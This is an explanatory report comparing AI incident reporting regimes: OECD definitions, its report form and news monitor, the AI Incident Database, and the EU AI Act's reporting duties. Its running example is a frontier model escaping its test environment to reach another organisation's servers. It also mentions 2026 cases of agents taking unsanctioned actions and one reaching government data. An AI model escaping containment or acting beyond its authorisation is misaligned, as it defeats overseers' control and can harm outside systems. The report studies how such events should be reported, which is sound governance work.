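# AI incident reporting for everyday harms and catastrophic near misses

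## What an incident reporting regime does, and the two kinds of event it must handle

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident reporting means notifying a responsible body, usually a government agency, when an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. A reporting regime is the set of rules and institutions that determine which events people must report, who files the reports, who receives and reads them, and what happens afterwards.

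Aviation and nuclear power have had such regimes for decades, but AI is only starting to get them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assessed 24 countries from public information, found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six.

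The events differ greatly. Suppose the software an employer buys to screen job applications rejects 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 72% of equally qualified applicants from another. Rejected applicants can't see the difference, and no single rejection proves it, but over 100,000 applications from the second group, 2,000 people are rejected who would otherwise have gone forward.

Suppose a company is testing the hacking skills of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at the leading edge of capability. The model escapes its sealed test environment and reaches another organisation's servers. Engineers notice and shut it down before it injures anyone or breaks anything. Similar events happened in 2026, at OpenAI and Anthropic among others, though in those cases the models did affect real systems.

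### Incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. Every near miss is therefore a hazard, but some hazards, such as a flaw that testers find before release, are not near misses.

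Wei and Heim use these terms differently. They count near misses as incidents and reserve "hazard" for a condition. In the longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe four stages on the way to harm. A hazard is a capability or condition that enables a system to do damage. It becomes a "situation" once the system enters an environment where the damage could happen, as when a company releases a model with a dangerous capability to the public. The third stage is a near miss, such as a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads, and the fourth is the harm event. Anyone comparing two sets of incident statistics has to check which definitions each one uses.

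By the definitions above, the escaped model is a near miss and the hiring tool is an incident, assuming the gap has no legitimate explanation. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems whether to count one incident or many when a single model harms many people. The hiring tool could count as one incident or as 2,000, one for each person harmed, though nobody can identify those people.

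It helps to separate frequency from severity, and to split severity into harm done and harm that could have followed. The hiring tool causes harm very often, but the harm to each person is modest. The escaped model did no harm and such events are still rare, but the same failure in a more capable model might do irreversible damage. The World Internet Conference makes a related distinction between urgency (harm already occurring, speed of spread, time left to intervene) and potential consequences (reach, duration, reversibility), and recommends different responses for different combinations. Frequent, contained harms call for a quick reaction, while effects that build up slowly call for long monitoring. When the worst outcome is widespread and irreversible, most of the work has to happen before deployment.

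A count of incidents obscures these differences. The OECD's monitor, which gathers media reports of AI incidents and hazards, held about 2,700 records for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025, and passed the 2025 figure within the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns that more records do not necessarily mean more events. There is also no agreement on how to analyse such data or compare it over time, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Neither of the two cases would change the total much, because the press would cover the hiring tool only if somebody compiled the statistics, and the escaped model would add a single record.

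### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries with established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From that literature they drew seven dimensions of a reporting regime, keeping only those that anyone specifying a reporting system must decide on.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
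| Policy goal | Learning from events; accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of event | Safety; rights; security |
| How far harm has materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

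Proposals for AI reporting systems often leave many of the seven dimensions unaddressed. Of 30 articles that Wei and Heim coded, three addressed all seven, 21 did not discuss anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory. The framework itself draws its evidence from the United States, concentrates on general-purpose AI, and mostly leaves out security incidents. A hiring tool may well be a narrow, single-purpose product, but the dimensions come from industries unrelated to language models, so there is little reason to think they would not apply to older kinds of software.

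The two events call for different policy goals. The hiring tool has kept people out of jobs, and they will naturally want someone held accountable. The escaped model has injured no one, and other developers most need to know how it got out.

Knowledge of the hiring tool's behaviour is split among several parties. The software company knows how the model works, the employer holds the record of who got through, and each applicant knows only one result. Wei and Heim find the same difficulty in the pesticide industry, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government departments all contribute information to the reporting system. With the escaped model, the developer holds nearly all the evidence in its own logs. If the developer stays silent, the only other likely witnesses are its employees and the organisation whose servers the model reached. The best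 body to receive a report may also differ between the two events. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, national and international systems concentrate on serious events and those that point to larger risks, while local or sector-specific systems are better suited to events of limited scope.

Both events are hard to classify. The hiring tool is a rights case, and most safety reporting systems in older industries have no category for those. Wei and Heim suggest this is because people, not technical systems, used to commit rights violations. A regime copied from aviation would miss the hiring tool. The escaped model is both a safety event and a security event. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reports for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), describes the usual distinction: safety protects outsiders from the AI system, and security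 protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. Security reports therefore require a lot of information about the attacker, but here the intruder is the AI system. The organisation it entered would want to file a security report about a break-in, while the developer would want to file a safety report about its own product. The two forms would require different facts.

It can be hard to tell whether harm has materialised. Harm is usually noticed when it occurs, while hazards come to light only through testing. The hiring tool is an exception, because its harm is real but shows up only when somebody compares groups. Events like the model's escape, which reveal a hazard without causing harm, are familiar in other industries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A regime that required reports only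 after an injury would have missed most of those incidents.

Both cases pose the same enforcement problem. Compulsory reporting generally covers grave harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious injury, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. The standard trigger, the legal test for when an event must be reported, therefore misses the hiring tool because each harm is small and the escaped model because there is no harm. Lowering the trigger for everyone would swamp the recipient with reports of little use. Loose wording is no better, because companies find the gaps. American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole, according to an analysis by Kesari that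 Wei and Heim cite.

The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance tries to cover cases like the hiring tool. It gives discriminatory recruitment AI as an example of a reportable event, but only where it interferes significantly with rights on a large scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). It is unclear whether a two-point gap qualifies. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues more broadly that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence, and so handles badly any harm that accumulates over many occurrences or arises between systems.

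An engineer who saw the model escape may want to report anonymously because she fears for her job, but a rejected applicant who wants the decision reversed has to give his name. Companies required to report are rarely anonymous to the recipient, though the recipient may withhold their names from the public.

The two reports should also lead to different responses. A report about the hiring tool should lead to an audit of outcomes by group, then a correction, then some notice to the people the tool turned away. For the escaped model, the urgent step is to privately warn other developers who run similar tests, before another model escapes through the same gap.

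### What a report is for

Wei and Heim focus on two goals, learning and accountability, and acknowledge others. For AI, five goals are worth separating. A report can give early warning so that somebody can act before the harm spreads, support learning about causes, help hold a company accountable, help the person harmed get redress, and add to public knowledge of which systems fail and how often. Designing a regime is difficult mostly because a rule that serves one of these goals can damage another.

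Early warning depends on speed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data in Australian government systems; the company learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Strict deadlines would prevent such delays, but a report written within days contains little about causes, which people need to understand to learn from an incident. EU law eases this conflict by accepting an incomplete first report and fuller ones later, though this works only if companies send the later reports and somebody investigates.

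The conflict between accountability and learning is harder to resolve through scheduling. People disclose less when they expect to be fined for what they reveal. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law barred the use of those reports in court. American aviation designed its best-known voluntary reporting system to address this problem. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system modeled on it attracted 23 of some 800 companies, so a promise not to punish does not bring in reports by itself.

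Accountability does not always reduce safety. Kesari also found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice.

The measures that make people willing to report also make redress harder. Once NASA-style editing has removed the names of the company and the product, a rejected applicant cannot use the report to challenge the decision. Publishing everything would help that applicant and inform the public, but a detailed account of how a model left its test environment could help an attacker, or another developer's careless user, repeat it. Companies that expect their reports to be used against them in court may also keep less detailed records from the start, leaving investigators with less to learn from.

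Wei and Heim conclude that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, and that a government wanting both may have to build several systems with one goal each. Their evidence comes from industries where the product and the typical accident were already familiar. The EU's framework, by contrast, is meant to provide early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust together, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025).

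### Who carries the legal duties

EU law distinguishes the provider, which builds an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant is neither, and the law treats them only as a person affected. The provider has the main duty to report for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in fields the EU AI Act lists as sensitive, including hiring. The deployer must monitor the system and pass on what it sees, according to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a guide to the rules in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. The main duty to report therefore falls on the software company, although the employer holds the figures that would reveal the gap.

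California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a different role, the frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only the largest training runs reach this threshold. One company can hold several of these roles at once. The developer of the escaped model may be both a frontier developer in California and the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, and would then have two sets of duties for the same event.

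The supervising authority is the public body that receives reports or enforces the rules. For high-risk systems in the EU, it is the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, a national body that checks products on sale. For the most capable general-purpose models, it is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It therefore seems better suited to receiving reports about an escaped model than about a hiring tool.

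Governments that write these rules therefore have to decide whether one regime can handle both kinds of event, or whether frequent everyday harms and rare, potentially catastrophic events need different thresholds, recipients and confidentiality rules.

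## The OECD's shared definitions, report form and incident monitor

Authorities in different countries can pool their reports only if they mean the same thing by an incident, and the OECD has tried to establish common definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote them in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* after reviewing more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. The OECD added a common report form in 2025, and it also runs a monitor that applies the definitions to the news. In July 2025, Wei and Heim still saw no consensus on what an AI incident is.

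### From a rights violation to a disaster

The full definition of an AI incident covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly cause any of four kinds of harm: "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people"; "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure"; violations of human rights, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and "harm to property, communities or the environment".

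In these categories, harm to health includes psychological harm, breaches of rights include hate speech and disinformation, and harm to property includes a company's loss of money or reputation. Harm can also arise before a model is released, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training it on proprietary material.

An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda aligned this wording with the EU AI Act's. The highest grade is an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

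Hazards, which include near misses, are events that "could plausibly lead to" any of the same four harms. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

The OECD's scheme covers both a lending model that discriminates against a minority, which is an incident in the rights category, and a model that could knock out a power grid, which is a serious hazard in the infrastructure category. The scheme is worse at distinguishing large dangers from small ones, because "serious hazard" is its highest grade for events that have not yet caused harm. A fault that could kill one person gets the same grade as a capability that could overwhelm a whole society. The definition of a hazard also sets no probability for "plausibly", so someone who reads the word broadly could call almost any capable model a hazard.

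The phrase "series of events" allows many small harms to add up to one serious incident. This partly answers whether the biased hiring tool caused one incident or 2,000, since a regulator could treat all the rejections as one series. Perset and Aranda do not specify when a series becomes serious, and they leave each jurisdiction to define "serious".

### Twenty-nine fields, seven of them compulsory

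In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the definitions into a report form with 29 fields in eight groups. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the OECD's portal of product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a separate public archive. They kept ten criteria because these appeared in at least three of the sources, and added 19 more to fill gaps, such as technical details of the model.

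| Group | Compulsory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; harm type | Quantified harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet (3) | None | Affected stakeholders; impact on human rights; OECD AI principles at stake |
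| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Role of the training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Role of the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

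A complete report can therefore omit when and where the event happened, which system it involved and who built that system. These omissions can be justified because anyone may file a report, and a rejected borrower may not know whose model the bank uses. But without a name and a date, an authority can't tell whether two reports concern the same system. Perset and colleagues allow countries to make more of the fields compulsory.

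To see how the form works, take a bank whose credit-scoring model rejects people from certain postcodes, most of them home to one ethnic minority, more often than equally creditworthy people elsewhere. A consumer group discovers the gap and reports it. The developer of the escaped model described earlier files a report as well. In outline, the two forms might look like this:

| Field | Biased credit model | Escaped frontier model |
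|---|---|---|
| Submitter | A public interest body | The developer |
| Relation of the AI system to the incident | Direct cause; also human error if the developer used flawed training data | Direct cause; also human error if staff misconfigured the test environment |
| Supporting material | A comparison of approval rates by postcode | Extracts from the developer's logs |
| Severity | Incident, or serious incident if the rejections count together | Hazard or serious hazard |
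| Harm type | Economic; fundamental rights | The harm that might have followed, such as damage to critical infrastructure |
| Date of first known occurrence | Unclear, since the gap emerged over months | The day of the escape |
| Quantified harm | An estimate of the extra rejections | None |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers | The business whose servers the model reached |
| Breadth of deployment | Broad, if many banks use the model | "Pilot project" at best, since the model was still in testing |
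| Level of autonomy | Low if a loan officer makes the decision, high if nobody does | High |
| Steps to reproduce | Send in pairs of applications that differ only in postcode | The escape route |

The severity of the escape is debatable. The organisation whose servers the model reached probably had to pay for an investigation, and Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property. That organisation could therefore reasonably tick "incident" while the developer ticks "hazard".

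The field for quantified harm fits neither case well. The consumer group can enter a number of people affected, but the form has no dedicated place for the two groups' approval rates or the total number of applications, which are needed to check the estimate. The developer has no harm to enter, and no field covers how bad the outcome could have been or how close it came to happening. Other developers would most want to know which safeguard failed and which one finally worked, but the developer can report this only in the free-text description.

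The single date field has a similar problem. The bias has no obvious first day, and investigators of the escape also need to know how long the model ran before anyone noticed. The European Commission's template has separate fields for an incident's start, end and detection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission does not formally define these fields, so the "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

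The form requires supporting material, but the consumer group may need the bank's own data to prove its case. The developer has plenty of evidence but has good reason to withhold some of it because of the risk of imitation. The form has no field for marking part of a report as confidential.

The form also doesn't settle how many reports to file. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). These actions could be filed as one report, ten or nineteen.

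### How a news article becomes an incident

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) extracts events from the news, so it does not have to wait for anyone to fill in the form. The OECD describes the method in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

AIM's articles come through Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same story into an "event". AIM retrieves about 1,000 events a day that have an AI-related tag, such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model uses short summaries to filter out events that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

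The models then classify the text of each article in the same way, and AIM gives the event the most common label among its articles. If the models labelled the summary an incident but label two of the three articles a hazard, AIM records a hazard. If they find neither in any article, AIM excludes the event.

Another model then writes a title and a summary and fills in details such as harm type, severity and country. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country, which is meant to balance popularity with geographical spread.

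In the last step, AIM looks for duplicates. It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten existing entries with the closest numbers. A language model then checks whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The process runs daily on events one to four days old, so an article that appears later will probably create a second entry for the same event. If a developer disclosed an escape in July and investigators published their findings in August, AIM might well count two events.

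The OECD's description of its incident monitor gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards it records each day, about ten and 30. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a count of 435 for one month at the start of 2026, or roughly 14 a day.

Automatic sorting is the only practical way to handle this many articles, but it makes the label depend on how journalists describe an event. The OECD does not verify the articles and gives no error rate for the sorting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a small test of a different tool on a similar task, in which a language model and three people judged whether database entries matched a question about injuries and damage involving self-driving cars. Agreement between the model and the people averaged 0.69, and agreement among the people was only 0.56,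 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The test was too small to prove much, but it suggests that replacing the model with human readers would not end disputes about classification.

### The AI Incident Database

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, send in news articles, academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what qualifies. Just 123 named people sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by mid-2026.

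The AIID defines incidents more loosely than the OECD does. It counts any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The database hosts several classification schemes to allow for reasonable disagreement about how to classify a case, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. AIM's automatic labels are more complete but may be unchecked.

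According to Help Net Security, the AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. These totals are provisional. Voice&Data (2026) reported 346 for 2025, based on an analysis by the Cybernews research team, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years keep changing.

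More recent figures suggest continued growth. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, or 36 a month. The 2025 total averaged 30 a month, although editors may add a case long after it happened. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents.

AIM held 14,530 entries at about the same time, ten times as many as the AIID. More than a third of them (5,312) were hazards. Some of the remaining difference arises because AIM splits long-running stories into separate entries and tends to pick up articles about general trends, which the AIID's editors try to filter out.

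Neither total is a count of harms. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a search of the AIID that found 12 entries for 2025 about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A few of these entries summarised statements about large numbers of users, so a language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

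### What the news leaves out

According to *A pragmatic classification framework*, an event must pass six filters before it enters either collection. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI had a part in it, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

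The losses at these six filters multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot conversation has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a case of a biased credit model has a 30% chance. About 53% of such conversations would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the credit cases would. The threefold difference at each filter would make the conversation 729 times as likely to be recorded.

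Databases that rely on news coverage are best at capturing acute, dramatic and novel events, especially those affecting articulate, well-resourced people in English-speaking countries, and worst at capturing slow harm to poor or remote communities. The paper gives an example of a missed case similar to the bank above. A credit model outside the English-speaking world marks down residents of certain postcodes, none of them can afford to pursue a claim, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. AIM's use of national rankings and some AIID contributors' use of translation software reduce the language problem, but neither helps when no article exists.

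The escaped model is dramatic enough to make the news, but journalists have to hear of it first. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents acting without authorisation during tests. If they hadn't published them, the monitors might have had nothing to record.

Changes in what the press finds interesting also distort the record. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's data into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme might decline because the harm has become rarer, or only because the press has stopped covering it. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen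 as a share of all AI news, though their number has risen. Dividing by the volume of news is a crude correction, and a proper one would require data on how much people use the systems.

### What a common form can achieve

The strongest argument for the OECD's form is that it helps authorities exchange information. Suppose the supplier of the biased credit model sells it to banks in Spain and Brazil. If regulators in both countries record the industry, the harm type and the version of the system, they can find each other's cases and work out whether the fault lies in the model or in one bank's data. Fixed answer options make this easier because software can match them across languages.

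Perset and colleagues urge countries to agree on a format before they build their own systems, since changing them afterwards would be expensive. The European Commission has already drafted its own template, which identifies the product by its EU database number, serial or batch number and software version. The OECD's form covers in more detail the setting in which people used the system and how autonomously it acted. An authority that converted a European report into the OECD format would have no dedicated field for some of the product details, and would have to ask the company for information missing from the European report.

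Even with identical forms, entries would not be fully comparable if each country decides what "serious" means, because two authorities could grade the same event differently. The optional fields are easier to fix. A country could require companies to supply the date, the country, the system's name and the developer's name, while leaving them optional for members of the public.

The OECD lists its *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding in its policy register, so the framework does not oblige anyone to file a report. It standardises what a report contains, including a severity scale that runs from hazard to disaster, but no grade on that scale triggers a duty. Each country decides who must file, how serious an event has to be, how quickly the report is due and which authority should get it.

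The OECD plans to open AIM to direct submissions and was still developing that channel in September 2025. It also intends to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which should bring in some of the discrimination cases that newspapers miss. Direct submissions would give people a place to report incidents, but the OECD has no power to demand a developer's logs or order a bank to correct its model.

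Those powers have to come from national or EU law, and few such laws exist yet. Of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, only 22% are legally binding. Where no law requires a report, the consumer group can still submit one, but the bank and the frontier developer, which hold most of the evidence, can choose not to.

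## The EU AI Act's two reporting tracks

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The company that sells the biased hiring tool would report under Article 73 and a frontier developer under Article 55, though a developer that sells its own hiring product may have to report under both. As of October 2026, only the Article 55 duty applies in practice, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems.

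### Four kinds of harm

Both duties use the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

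The OECD's definition of a serious incident is almost the same, but it counts rights violations only if they are serious, and it also covers serious harm to communities.

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) gives examples that include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are common in software, so whether an incident must be reported depends almost entirely on the four harms. One of those harms must have occurred, which excludes cases where a model escapes but injures no one and damages nothing.

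The Commission draws on the rules for medical devices to define serious harm to health. Such harm includes a life-threatening injury, impairment of a bodily function, hospitalization, and a psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day. A chatbot conversation that put a user in hospital could meet this test, but Article 73 would not apply to most such cases because general conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

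The infrastructure test is much harder to meet because the disruption has to be serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that forces an operator to rebuild physical infrastructure, contaminated water or soil, and lost records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. A one-day regional blackout caused by a faulty AI system would probably not qualify unless it also killed someone or destroyed equipment that is hard to replace.

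Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For environmental damage, the Commission considers its extent, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and the environment's earlier condition.

### How the Commission reads cause and scale

The words "directly or indirectly" matter because a person usually acts on a high-risk system's output before any harm occurs. If indirect causes didn't count, the provider could nearly always blame that person. The European Commission proposes a familiar legal test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. If a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient is harmed, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The same is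 true if a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

The Commission also limits the reporting duty to cases where the system was used for its intended purpose, or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the harm did not stem from users' unexpected errors. A software company might therefore argue that a recruiter who never checked the rejected CVs was using the tool wrongly, although the Commission's recruitment example suggests that this argument would fail.

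Article 3(49) includes the word "serious" in three of its categories but not in the fourth, infringements of rights. Read literally, it would make a hiring tool's unlawful rejection of a single applicant reportable. The Commission rejects that reading because Article 73 is about serious incidents, and because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. It would limit the duty to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). Its examples are discriminatory recruitment software, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

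The worry about volume is reasonable, but the legal argument is open to challenge. The phrase "on a large scale" does not appear in Article 3(49), and a court might conclude that lawmakers left out "serious" on purpose. The scale test also works badly for grave harm to one person. If a false biometric match led the police to lock up an innocent man for a month, the interference with his rights would be significant but hard to call large-scale. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), written before the Commission's draft, had already identified assessing the "serious" threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. A number, or at least a range, would help the 27 countries apply it consistently.

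All of this is provisional. Article 73 told the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus appeared in late July 2026, reports that there was still no final version. The draft has gaps, including an unfinished sentence on when a provider should involve a notified body (an organisation that certifies products).

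### From the provider to the national authority

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, the draft guidance uses the place where the deployer does business. Some countries are not ready to receive reports. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had given the Commission a contact point for their authorities, and that several had not yet appointed authorities for some kinds of system.

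The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must do so within 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

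The two-day limit could matter a great deal for diffuse harm, because a company might have to report a credit model that discriminated in several countries faster than a fatal accident. This is uncertain because the Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, not equal treatment. The Commission also requires a widespread infringement to qualify as a serious incident first. Any of these deadlines would be difficult to enforce for a gap between groups that emerges over months, because it is hard to name the day the company became aware of it.

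Deployers, such as employers, have a smaller role. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including reporting.

If it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission expects the provider to send an incomplete first report. Article 73 allows this and sets no deadline for the complete report.

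After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include software updates, changes to log files and the overwriting of training data. The provider doesn't need permission, so the rule shouldn't delay an urgent fix for long. But a company must think about evidence before it retrains a biased model, since retraining could destroy the only proof of how the bias arose.

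The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's general law on product safety checks, which provides for withdrawals and recalls. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action.

When a report concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under the Omnibus's changes to the AI Act, these bodies now request documents from that authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if it does not already have them. They can still question companies directly where other laws give them that power. An equality body with weak powers of its own will therefore depend on a product regulator to pass on both the report and the evidence.

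### Where another EU law already requires a report

Many high-risk systems operate in sectors that have their own reporting rules. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. If another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices.

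The European Commission names three laws with equivalent reporting duties. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, operators of essential services must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also requires notice within 24 hours when an incident significantly disrupts, or could significantly disrupt, an essential service. DORA, a law on digital resilience in finance, covers major computer failures at banks and insurers.

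Under this reduction, the type of harm determines where an event is reported. Suppose a power company uses AI to decide which districts lose electricity during a shortage. If the system fails and destroys a substation, the report goes to the cybersecurity or infrastructure authority. If it works smoothly but keeps cutting off poor districts because it relies on a stand-in for household income, the report is made under the AI Act. The Commission gives a similar example from lending, of a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods. In energy, finance and medicine, reports under Article 73 will therefore mostly cover discrimination and other rights cases, while accidents will still be reported to the sector's own regulator.

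Article 73 grants the reduction to providers that are themselves subject to an equivalent law. The software company that sells the load-shedding system may not be subject to one, even though the power company is. In one passage, the Commission treats the whole infrastructure sector as covered and leaves only rights cases to be reported under the AI Act. But in another, it expects an AI provider to treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident when it learns that an operator has reported the disruption under NIS2. A provider that followed only the first passage might not report a destroyed substation to anyone.

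Makers of AI-equipped lifts and toys may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and the law for their product. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars and aircraft. The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from Article 73 as well, but it requires the Commission to add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### When Article 73 starts to bind

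Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The Omnibus postpones most of the high-risk rules but, on its face, not Article 73.

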